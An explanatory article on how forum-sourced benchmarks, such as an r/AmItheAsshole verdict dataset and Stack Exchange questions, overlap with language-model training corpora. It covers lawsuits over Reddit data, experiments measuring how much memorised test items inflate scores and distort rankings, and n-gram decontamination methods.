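# Benchmarks built from public forums that language models have already trained on

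## How do the same forum threads end up in both training data and tests?

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a reference answer that a person or a program uses to score what the model writes. Good questions are slow and expensive to write, so many benchmark makers take theirs from public sites where people have already asked and answered them, such as Reddit, the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites, or Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics. A forum benchmark is a test that takes its questions, reference answers or both from posts on a public discussion site.

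Companies that build language models collect text from the same forums that benchmark builders use. The threads there (posts with their replies, votes and labels) are plentiful, public and full of explanations. So a model may have been trained on a test question, and often its answer, before anyone tests it. This is usually called contamination, which means that test questions or their answers appear, word for word or in substance, in a model's training data. A contaminated model might still work out the answer, or it might recall it from the thread, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

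The kind of answer a model can memorise depends on the forum. On a mathematics forum, the reference answer is usually a number that anyone can check, and on a programming forum it is code that runs or fails to run. On a forum for moral disputes or personal advice, it is a crowd verdict, a reference answer made from users' votes or comments, with no checkable fact behind it. Unlike a correct number, a memorised crowd verdict records only what some users thought.

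### From text to model

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining. Its developer assembles a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the training procedure works to reduce the quantity

−Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

which means that it adjusts the model until the tokens that did come next look more probable than they did before. The part that matters for contamination is the context, to the right of the bar. When a document holds a question and then its answer, pretraining raises the probability of that answer after that question, and this is just what a tester later measures. When question and answer lie in separate documents, the link is much weaker. Developers do join documents end to end to fill a training sequence, as Magnusson, Bhagia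 and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, explain in their study of how well models predict text from hundreds of different sources. But a post and the replies to it would normally become neighbours that way only by luck.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using examples, ratings or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Forum threads are useful here too, because votes already rank the replies. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for instance, consists of pairs of Reddit replies, one upvoted more than the other. Developers often state a training cutoff, the date after which they say no text entered the pretraining corpus. Post-training data can be newer, which is one of several reasons not to rely too heavily on the cutoff.

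### One thread, two routes

Threads from r/AmItheAsshole, one of the user-run forums (subreddits) that make up Reddit, are used both as training text and as test questions. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) traces the forum to an office dispute in 2013. Marc Beaulac, who had to wear a suit to work, had kept the air conditioning on although a colleague in beach clothes complained of the cold, and he wanted strangers to say who was in the wrong. By 2022, Reddit was reporting the forum as its most-viewed community.

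The procedure has since become formal. A poster describes a conflict and commenters judge it. After 18 hours, a bot tallies the comments and labels the post with the crowd verdict: YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole"), ESH ("everyone sucks here"), NAH ("no assholes here") or INFO (more information needed). Suppose somebody in 2019 posted a dispute like Beaulac's and the crowd ruled NTA.

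One way forum threads enter training data is through pretraining corpora such as Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus on which the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models. Dolma's makers published it so that outsiders could study it. It includes a large collection of Reddit text, in which r/AmItheAsshole ranks third among subreddits by number of posts, behind r/AskReddit and r/politics, according to Magnusson and colleagues.

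In Dolma, the story mostly appears without the verdict. The corpus stores each post and comment as a separate document, without rebuilding the conversation, and excludes posts shorter than 400 characters and comments shorter than 500. A typical Reddit post is about four hundred words long, by Reagle's estimate, so the thermostat story easily passes the filter. A reply such as "NTA, she owns a sweater" is too short. A reply that argues for the same verdict at enough length to pass is kept, but in a separate document from the story.

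That separation is incomplete, however. Posters often add a note to their story later, and some of these notes reveal the ruling. Because the note is part of the post, splitting posts from comments doesn't remove it. A crawler that saves the whole web page would also keep the story and its replies together. And some subreddits exist to combine a story and its replies into a new post, which a corpus built like Dolma would hold as a single document.

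Whether a question and its answer appear together in training data therefore depends on how the corpus is formatted. Another open corpus, the Pile, takes the opposite approach for Stack Exchange, where each document consists of a question followed by its highest-voted answers. A programming or mathematics question from that site does appear with its reference answer.

The other route takes the thread into a test. In early 2020 O'Brien, in *AITA for making this?*, released a public dataset of posts from the subreddit together with their verdicts. O'Brien took the identifiers and scores of posts from Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit, and then fetched the text and the other details from Reddit's own programming interface, covering everything up to January 1, 2020. Three filters followed:

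- A post needed a score of at least 3, which cut the collection from about 355,000 posts to about 111,000.
- Posts with a blank or redacted body went out. Redaction was, in O'Brien's words, "surprisingly common".
- One-off joke verdicts ("the pizza is the asshole") went out as well, and so, where O'Brien could spot them, did edits in which the author revealed the ruling.

About 63,000 posts remained, fewer than one in five of the original posts. Each has one row in a table, with its title, text, verdict, score, date and number of comments. The table omits the comments themselves because a popular post can have thousands.

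O'Brien meant the data to be used for predicting the ruling from the story. That makes it a small forum benchmark, with each post as a question and its verdict as the reference answer. As a baseline, O'Brien merged the rulings into two classes, according to whether they blamed the poster, and trained a simple statistical classifier on word counts alone. It reached 62% accuracy. The five words most informative about the verdict were "mom", "wife", "mother", "dad" and "edit". O'Brien thought "edit" was on the list because people whom the crowd condemns go back and edit their posts. Some of those edits may also hint at the outcome in ways that the cleaning missed, though O'Brien did not count them. In either case, the question contains words that the poster wrote after the crowd had begun to answer it.

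### Which corpora hold forum posts

When people say that a model was "trained on Reddit", they may mean Reddit posts or the web pages that those posts link to. For GPT-2, its 2019 model, OpenAI built a corpus named WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, using Reddit's votes as a quality filter. The corpus included news articles that Reddit users were discussing, but not the discussions themselves. A model trained only on WebText would therefore have had little chance to memorise an r/AmItheAsshole thread, unless some other page had quoted it. O'Brien took the threshold of 3 from OpenAI, but applied it to the posts themselves.

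Later corpora include the forum posts, and Magnusson and colleagues list the parts of several of these corpora. Two of the Pile's 22 parts are forums, Stack Exchange and Hacker News (a discussion site for technology news). The open models GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia all trained on the Pile. Stack Exchange is also one of the seven parts of RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce the training data mix of Meta's first LLaMA model.

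Dolma's Reddit collection covers nearly every subreddit that a benchmark maker would think of. Besides r/AmItheAsshole, the hundred largest by number of posts include r/relationships (fifth), r/relationship_advice (sixth), r/legaladvice (thirty-ninth), and r/changemyview (twelfth), where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Anyone who wants real requests for personal advice or examples of successful persuasion is likely to start with these.

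Forum text also gets into training data without anyone choosing it. C4 is a filtered copy of a general web crawl from April 2019. The MacRumors forums rank 22nd among its internet domains by number of pages, and the question-and-answer site of the software company SAP ranks 53rd. Any forum whose pages are open to crawlers may be in the data, even if no corpus maker has named it.

Open corpora provide the best evidence, because anyone with enough disk space can search the text. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built tools to do this and ran them on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. They also pointed out that little of this applies to the models most people use. The developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data.

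To judge a closed model's score on a forum benchmark, an outsider would need to know whether the thread was in the training corpus, whether the replies appeared next to the post, how many times the text was repeated, and whether anyone removed known test questions before training. Without access to the corpus, the outsider has to rely on indirect evidence, and some of the best comes from contracts and court cases.

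### Licences and lawsuits

Until 2023, Reddit was unusually open, and researchers and companies could download posts in bulk through its programming interface or from Pushshift. That summer, Reddit restricted the interface and began charging for it. Reagle gives several reasons, including that the company wanted to become profitable before going public and that AI companies were probably training their models on terabytes of its content. Pushshift shut down and later returned in a limited form for moderators only. But the older bulk copies stayed in circulation, and Reagle could still download files for forty advice subreddits, many running from the first post through 2023.

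Reddit then began to sell access to data it had previously given away. By its stock market listing in March 2024, it had data licences worth $203 million over two to three years, including $60 million from Google. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, mentions agreements covering the use of Reddit content in Google's and OpenAI's AI tools. Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network, announced partnerships with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI in May.

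A licence is good evidence that a company may read a forum, but weaker evidence that any particular model was trained on it. The company might use the posts for pretraining, for post-training, or only to look things up while answering a user. O'Brien obtained the text and verdict of each post through Reddit's own interface, so a licensee with similar access could have both in one record, whereas Dolma separates them. It is not publicly known whether any licensee trains on the posts in that form.

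Reddit has also sued companies that it says took the content without a licence. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had scraped the site to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was essentially a copyright dispute. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in late March 2026 and sent all five claims, including breach of contract and trespass, back to the state court.

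The order decides only where the case will be heard, so it does not prove what Claude was trained on. Some of its sentences read like findings against Anthropic, for example that Reddit's user agreement binds the company. But they rest on Reddit's allegations, as Rijo notes, and Anthropic had not yet had to answer these on the merits.

The second suit concerns a different use of forum posts. Reddit filed its *Complaint* (2025) that October in a federal court in New York against Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and against SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, which it accuses of scraping or helping with scraping. According to Loeb & Loeb, Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect snippets of Reddit posts from Google's result pages and fed them into a database that its system consults when it writes an answer.

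Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity called Reddit's chain of accusations a "daisy chain" and replied that merely buying scraped data creates no liability under the law in question. The judge let most of the case go ahead. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) dates the news to July 31, 2026. The surviving claims rest mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical barriers to copyrighted work. The judge dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because copyright law already covers them. Judge Thompson, however, had held that Reddit's claims against Anthropic, two of which have the same names, go beyond copyright.

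Reddit's allegation against Perplexity is about looking up posts, not pretraining, but it also matters for testing. A model with a search tool can find the thread and its verdict during the test, even if none of the thread was in its training data. A tester who wants to rule out recall therefore also has to switch off the search tool.

### Why one thread exists in many copies

Reagle describes how Reddit users repost and retell popular threads from the advice subreddits. On r/BestofRedditorUpdates, users search the archives and compile about ten stories a day from original posts, later updates and comments, and r/AmItheAsshole is among their five most popular sources. A bot fills r/AITAFiltered with divisive threads, those in which no more than 70% of the votes went the same way. Other users post screenshots of threads to r/TwoHotTakes, which began as a forum for discussing a podcast about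 Reddit stories.

People also retell the posts outside Reddit, in podcasts, newspaper articles and video channels. One TikTok channel with 3.5 million followers uses a synthetic voice to read them aloud. Part of the Pile consists of YouTube subtitles, so a thread narrated in a video could enter a corpus as a transcript that includes the narrator's remarks on the verdict.

Researchers also make copies of the threads, as O'Brien did. O'Brien put the scraping code on GitHub, made the cleaned table downloadable with a single command, added a sample of 10,000 posts for quick experiments and planned to refresh the data every month. Other people can reuse such a table, subdivide it and upload it elsewhere. The dataset made for testing is then a public file that a crawler can pick up for training data.

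Posters on advice forums often delete their posts or abandon their accounts, and moderators remove stories too, but the bulk files, compilations and datasets keep whatever they had already collected. A benchmark maker who collects live posts may no longer find a thread that an older corpus still contains.

Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama are duplicates. These figures don't measure how often forum threads recur. Much of the Pile's duplication exists because its makers deliberately repeated sources they thought valuable. A count of duplicate documents also misses the copies described above, since a compilation adds new text around the old post and a narrator changes the wording. How often forum threads are repeated is unknown, but it probably varies widely, with most posts rarely copied and a few copied in many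 places.

O'Brien's minimum score of 3 is a sensible way to filter out junk, and it removed more than two thirds of the posts. But the remaining posts are the ones people liked, and people repost, narrate and compile what they like. A test that uses votes to select for quality will therefore tend to include the threads that had the most chances to enter a model's training data.

### Four degrees of exposure

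A model that "has seen the test" may have had any of four degrees of exposure to a given question, and the consequences differ.

1. *Related text only.* The model has read other threads of the same sort, such as a hundred quarrels about office temperature, but neither this thread nor a semantic duplicate of it (a text that says the same in different words).
2. *The question.* The model has read the post itself, without the reference answer. A thread in Dolma is in this position if its author added no revealing edit and no compilation of it got into the corpus.
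3. *The question with its answer.* Both stood in one document, so that pretraining tied the one to the other. Stack Exchange threads in the Pile are like this, and so are the compilations on Reddit.
4. *The finished benchmark file.* The model has read the test as the researcher published it, with the same selection of questions, the same trimming of the text and the same labels. O'Brien's table would count if a crawler had collected it.

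Only the first degree falls outside contamination. That line suits questions with checkable answers better than it suits crowd verdicts. Somebody who has read a thousand solved geometry problems has learned geometry, and still has to work out the answer to the next one. But O'Brien's word counter got 62% of the crowd's rulings right on posts it had not trained on, using only how often each word occurs in a post and its title. A language model that has read many r/AmItheAsshole threads could learn far more about how that crowd judges, and would then agree with it on new stories too. Whether this is skill at moral judgement or familiarity with one forum depends on what the test is for, and removing the test questions from the training data would not settle it.

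The second degree matters even though the model has no answer to recall. The post may contain hints, such as those in its edits, and long replies elsewhere in the corpus often repeat enough of the story for a reader to match them to the post. Benchmark makers also have little control over whether a thread moves from the second degree to the third. The same thread can be at different degrees in different corpora, depending on how each corpus maker split up the pages.

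The fourth degree occurs in practice. In the corpora they searched, Elazar and colleagues found material from well-known test sets, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and parts of the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections of language tasks. None of these is a forum benchmark, but they entered the corpora as public files, as O'Brien's table could.

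Developers can reduce exposure by decontamination, the removal of training documents that match known test items. For the models they trained themselves, Magnusson and colleagues removed a whole training document if any paragraph of at least 13 tokens exactly matched a paragraph of their test text. This rule catches verbatim copies but misses retellings. It also works only if the test already exists when the developer prepares the corpus. Newly written questions cannot appear in an earlier corpus, but the threads in a forum benchmark had been public for months or years before anyone made them into a test. A developer who trained a model during that time had no list of questions to remove.

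## How much does having seen a thread raise a model's score?

A thread can be in a model's training data without changing the model's score. The thread raises the score only if the model was trained on it (exposure), some trace of it remains in the model's parameters at test time (memorisation), and that trace turns a wrong answer into a right one. Inflation is the difference between the model's score and the score it would have had without contamination.

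Each of these steps can fail. Later training may erase what the model learned from the thread. Seeing a solution may raise the probability the model assigns to its words without enabling the model to write it out. Even a perfectly memorized answer doesn't raise the score if the model could have solved the problem anyway.

### A formula for inflation

Suppose a model would answer a share *a* of the test questions correctly without recall. It has seen a share *c* of the questions in training, and it recalls the answer to a seen question with probability *r*. On unseen questions it scores *a*. On a seen question it either recalls the answer or falls back on its ordinary accuracy, so its overall score S is

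S = (1 − c) × a + c × [r + (1 − r) × a],

which simplifies to

S = a + c × r × (1 − a).

On a test of 1,000 questions with a = 0.60, c = 0.80 and r = 0.25, the model has seen 800 questions and recalls the answers to 200 of them. It would have got 120 of those right anyway, so recall adds 80 correct answers. Although the model has seen 80% of the test, its score rises by only eight percentage points, from 0.60 to 0.68.

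The same amount of recall helps a weak model more than a strong one, because the gain is proportional to (1 − a). With c and r unchanged, a model with a = 0.20 gains 16 points and a model with a = 0.90 gains 2.

The formula assumes that the model is as likely to recall the answer to a question it would fail as to one it would solve. If this is false, r should be the recall rate on the questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the model still recalls 25% of seen answers overall, but only 10% on those harder questions. Its score is then 0.632. If it recalls 40% on the harder questions, its score is 0.728. The score is 0.60 if the model recalls only answers to questions it could have solved anyway, and 0.80 if all 200 recalled answers belong to questions it would have failed.

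For forum threads, the formula could overstate or understate inflation. Easy questions tend to have short answers, which are easier to memorise, and this would make the formula overstate inflation. But people may repost famous hard problems most often, which would make it understate inflation.

The formula also assumes that a recalled answer earns the point. This is nearly always true when the benchmark maker took the reference answer from the same thread, even if that answer is wrong. In that case, a model can score by recalling the mistaken accepted reply but not by working out the right answer.

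### Planting test questions in the training data

A tester can't work out a, c and r from the score alone. Some researchers have therefore deliberately trained models on test questions, then compared their scores with scores on questions kept out of training, or with the scores of models that weren't trained on the test questions.

An early experiment of this kind on a large scale was by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained small models from scratch and planted questions from seven multiple-choice tests at random positions in the training text, repeating some questions more than others. They kept another 10,000 questions out as a control. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model whose developers recommended it. The percentages of correct answers were:

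| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

The models had seen every question in a contaminated column, so c = 1 and the formula gives r directly. With four copies, r was 0.10 in the smallest model and 0.32 in the largest. The researchers tried a single copy only in preliminary runs, where it often made a difference of one or two points, within their margin of error.

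These gaps shrink with further training. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in the training of the 124-million-parameter model. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of fresh text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had not seen. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, some of the advantage remained. They also inserted four copies of each of four tests partway through the training of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B. Its scores on those tests rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training.

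One reason for the forgetting is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate at step i is γᵢ and the decay setting is λ, then the direct contribution of an update at step t₁ has shrunk by step t₂ to a fraction

w = (1 − γₜ₁₊₁λ) × … × (1 − γₜ₂λ)

of its original size. In practice the models forgot faster than this. From the formula, Bordt and colleagues estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's much larger Llama 3 405B the first 10%. That leaves plenty of data that the models might still remember.

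The most important finding for forums is that questions whose copies were spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than questions whose copies came mostly at the end. Copies of a popular thread, including reposts and compilations, are probably spread out in the same way. But those copies differ from one another, whereas Bordt and colleagues tested the exact text they had planted.

### Writing out an answer is harder to memorise

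On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, so even a faint memory of the thread can raise its score. Such a memory helps less with mathematics and programming questions from forums, which usually ask for a written answer.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on zero to ten copies solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly perfect. When the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, scores fell back to the level of models trained on no copies.

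Yet even one copy had a detectable effect on loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. The researchers measured each model's average loss per token on the reference solutions, then fitted a curve to the clean models to estimate the lowest loss a model could reach with unlimited computing power and no contamination. Almost every model that had trained on a single copy had a loss below that estimate. The estimate is extrapolated from five small models, and some of the improvement may come from learning how MATH solutions are typically written. But these models seem to have memorised something about the test without getting any more answers right.

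A little arithmetic explains how that can happen. Suppose a model gives each next token of a memorised solution a probability of 99%. It will then reproduce a solution of 100 tokens without a slip about 37% of the time, and one of 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. Real models get surer as they go along, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as approximately

E + A × t^(−α),

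where E is the uncertainty that never goes away, A sets how much uncertainty there is at the start, and α is the speed at which it declines. If E is above zero, the chance of completing the solution falls exponentially with its length. With enough copies, E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, and the model can then recite solutions of any length with a fair chance of success.

Testers often have a model choose its words with some randomness, which weakens this kind of recall. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models. For models with 1,000 copies of the test in their training data, it cut scores by a factor of about 40.

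Ten copies of a forum thread could still raise the score of a more capable model. The models in this experiment were so weak at mathematics that they had to recite a whole solution to get the answer. A model that can already do most of the problem might need to remember only the final number or a key substitution. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest one tested was tiny. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the thresholds may shift at larger scales.

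### Post-training can bring the advantage back

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining, so it matters how post-training affects its score on a test it has partly forgotten. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that the advantage from having seen a test can disappear and then return.

Researchers took four existing models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 families, and trained a clean and a contaminated version of each on another 25 billion tokens. For the contaminated version, they added five copies of two tests, GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks), to the first 2 billion tokens. In the run they followed most closely, the contaminated version's score rose sharply when it was trained on the test items, then fell back. By the end of the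 25 billion tokens, the clean and contaminated versions scored about the same.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained both versions on clean data in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question and training rewards the better ones, which were scored by automatic rules in this study. Both methods reopened the gap. With one exception, the contaminated version led by more than 2 points, and the largest gap was 4 points. The models had therefore retained some of what they learned from the test items, even after the training that had closed the gap.

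These gaps are small enough for chance to matter. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, and at that size Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula for error bars gives a margin of roughly 3.5 to 4 points either way for mid-range scores. That margin leaves out the variation that would come from repeating the training. A 2-point gap in one model therefore proves little, but nearly all the gaps point in the same direction, which is better evidence.

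Fine-tuning doesn't always help recall. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. In models that had seen more than ten copies of the test, loss on the test solutions rose, apparently because the new training overwrote part of what they had memorised. With fewer than ten copies the loss fell, but it also fell in models that had never seen the test, so this result doesn't show whether fine-tuning restored any recall.

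Of these experiments, Kocyigit and Yildirim's is the closest to what happens with an ordinary forum thread, because the model trained on a few copies, then on a lot of other text, and then went through post-training. But the copies all arrived early and close together, which may have made them easier to forget. They also used the same prompt format as the test, which probably made them easier to recall, whereas a forum post has its own title, greetings and digressions, which a benchmark maker usually trims.

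### Exposure without any help from ability

In all these experiments, the models could answer some questions by ability as well as by recall. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 tasks that can't be solved by ability. In each one, the model picks one of four values to complete a database query or a small Python program. The right value depends on an arbitrary link between a key and a value that can't be worked out from the task. Without exposure, a model gets 25% right by guessing.

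Singh tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and each kind of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one on the links for half of the tasks and the other on the links for the remaining half. Each task therefore had one adapter that was trained on its link and one that wasn't, so the comparison can't be skewed by the training data containing easier questions.

Each link appeared 64 times in training, in two formats. This exposure raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.2 points on the database tasks and 7.2 on the Python tasks, and Gemma's by 10.7 and 4.3. With a = 0.25 and c = 1, these gains mean that r was between about 0.04 and 0.14, so even after 64 presentations the models recalled at most about one link in seven.

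The exact effect sizes depend on Singh's settings. At test time, Singh reduced the adapters to between 28% and 44% of full strength, which must have weakened recall. Singh also says that the experiment doesn't estimate the effect of contamination that occurs naturally on the web. Of all the experiments here, it least resembles training on a forum thread, because a thread usually explains its answer and appears among billions of other documents. But it shows most clearly that exposure alone can raise a score, and that a record of exposure is a poor predictor of the size of the increase.

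If a small model saw a few scattered copies of a thread and has since trained on plenty of other text, a reasonable guess is that it gains between zero and about four points on the questions it has seen. The gain could be well above that if the copies came late in training. Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on the largest current models. They can memorise more from each copy, but they also train on far more text that could make them forget it. They are not immune, though. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, because it judged the test increasingly contaminated (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

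### Is recall a kind of ability?

One could accept all these figures and still deny that they show an error. Programmers often consult old Stack Overflow answers, and remembering those answers makes them better at their jobs. Similarly, a model that learned an answer from a forum can reply correctly to a user who asks the question.

Whether this is a good objection depends on what the score is meant to predict. Suppose a company wants the model from the earlier example to answer its customers' questions, and 20% of these match threads that the model has seen. The model should get

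0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.62

of them right. The benchmark reported 0.68. Recall is a real and useful ability here, and the benchmark still exaggerates it, because familiar questions are four times as common in the test as in the job. If every customer's question is new, the right prediction is 0.60.

So the objection is correct when the test contains familiar questions in the same proportion as the job does. A forum benchmark is unlikely to meet that condition, because filters such as O'Brien's minimum score favour popular threads over the unusual problems that people bring to a model.

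Many researchers want a score to predict success on new problems. In *Position*, a paper in favour of using AI competitions for evaluation, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) call leakage and contamination the most important and difficult problems in evaluating generative AI. They want to measure how well a model does on tasks that are entirely new to it, and a recalled answer is worthless for that purpose. But benchmark makers often don't say what their scores are for. *Measuring what matters*, a review of benchmarks by the Oxford Internet Institute, found that only about half came with any justification that they measure what they should. For the others, there is no way to decide whether recall is an error.

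A better version of the objection is that a model can learn a method from a thread, not just an answer. That would be ordinary learning, which you can check for by testing the model on related questions it hasn't seen. Kocyigit and Yildirim did this with GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and HumanEval, a separate programming test. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the tests they had seen. After GRPO, they also had an advantage on the related tests, though a smaller one, so they may have learned something more general. HumanEval is the stronger evidence for this, since a model might recognise a GSM8K problem behind its GSMPlus version.

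### Can the ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

People often use a benchmark just to find out which of two models is better, and if having seen the threads raises both scores equally, the answer doesn't change. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist and the author of a new book on benchmarks, makes a related argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that in image recognition, a model's accuracy on one dataset was a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models stayed much the same. He concludes that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for ranking models.

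The inflation formula shows when this reasoning carries over to contamination. Write k for c × r, the share of the whole test that a model recalls. Then

S = k + (1 − k) × a.

If k is the same for every model, S always rises with a, so the ranking is correct. But the gaps between models shrink. With k = 0.20, a true difference of ten points appears as eight, so a tester needs more questions to be sure of it.

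If k differs between models, the ranking can be wrong. The model in the example scored 0.68 with a true accuracy of 0.60. A competitor with a true accuracy of 0.66 and no exposure would score 0.66 and rank lower.

Models differ in k because developers hold different licences and format their corpora differently. But even identical exposure doesn't guarantee equal recall. In Singh's experiment, the same exposure helped Gemma more than Mistral on the database tasks and less on the Python tasks. Recall can also exaggerate or erase a real lead. In the table from Bordt and colleagues, the largest model leads the smallest by 10 points on unseen questions and by 19 points on questions with four copies. With 144 copies, the smallest model is a point ahead, and all four models score close to the maximum.

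Hardt makes an exception for language models because, unlike the older image models, they don't all learn from the same training set. He writes that a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it.

There is good evidence that unequal preparation distorts comparisons between models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Among models trained with equal computing power, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 19 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. After the researchers trained all the models on the same practice material, both leads shrank to half a point.

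Most of this was probably not recall. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format, where the tester checks which answer text has the highest probability under the model. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models did lead. Practice at multiple choice would explain that difference, while memory of particular questions would not. The researchers regard such practice as legitimate, unlike training on the test items.

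Giving models equal practice also makes different benchmarks rank them more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs before the fine-tuning and about 88% after it, on average. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for two mathematics tests, using a reinforcement learning method that needs no practice material.

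It is less clear that giving every model the same practice would correct a ranking distorted by recall. Practice evens out how well the models know the type of task, but it doesn't give every model the answers that one of them has memorised. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, clean fine-tuning on the task brought back the contaminated models' advantage. On a forum benchmark, equal practice could therefore remove the advantage of knowing the task but revive the advantage of having memorised answers, and the tester couldn't tell this from the new ranking alone.

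## What can be found by searching the training data itself?

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the test questions to check whether the model could have recalled them. An exact search for each whole question would miss a copy with one changed character, so researchers search for shorter pieces. They usually measure n-gram overlap, a match of n consecutive words or tokens between a test question and a training document.

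### Matching a short post

Suppose a benchmark maker uses this invented post as a test question:

> My roommate eats my leftovers, so last night I hid them in a box labelled cat food. Was I wrong?

A search for it has four steps:

1. *Split.* Put the text in lower case, drop the punctuation and list every run of n words. A text of L words has L − n + 1 runs. This post has 20 words, so it has 13 runs of eight words, starting with "my roommate eats my leftovers so last night".
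2. *Index.* Store the runs from all the test questions in a table that gives, for each run, the questions it comes from.
3. *Match.* Go through the training documents and look up each of their eight-word runs in the table.
4. *Decide.* Work out what share of the question's runs turned up, and call the question contaminated if the share is above a threshold.

The result depends heavily on n. Suppose the training data contains the same post after its author changed "hid" to "put", and an unrelated post that reads, "My sister borrowed my car, so last night I hid the keys. Was I wrong?"

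| Length of run | Runs in the question | Found in the edited copy | Found in the unrelated post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 18 | 15 (83%) | 4 (22%) |
| 8 words | 13 | 5 (38%) | 0 |
| 13 words | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A search for 13-word runs misses a copy of the short question that differs by one word, because every run includes that word. A search for three-word runs finds the copy but also matches unrelated text that contains phrases such as "so last night". If the search pools matches from a whole corpus, it will find nearly every three-word run in the question somewhere. One changed word matters less in a long post. In a 400-word post, it breaks at most 13 of the 388 thirteen-word runs.

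In 2020, OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for benchmark text by looking for matching runs of 13 words, and researchers still follow that protocol. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), this rule flagged 0.13% of the documents in DCLM, a large open web corpus, as overlapping with 12 benchmarks. Much shorter runs can match too much text to be useful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter for malicious prompts whose developers first tried runs of four characters. That rule removed 92–96% of their candidate training texts, so they switched to runs of three words.

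Even a 13-token match can be too short to indicate copying in code, because programmers write the same things over and over. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, removed 907 files that shared a 13-token run with a benchmark solution. A generic idiom for splitting a list accounted for 380 of them. The team deleted these files anyway, because it preferred losing harmless code to leaving in a test answer.

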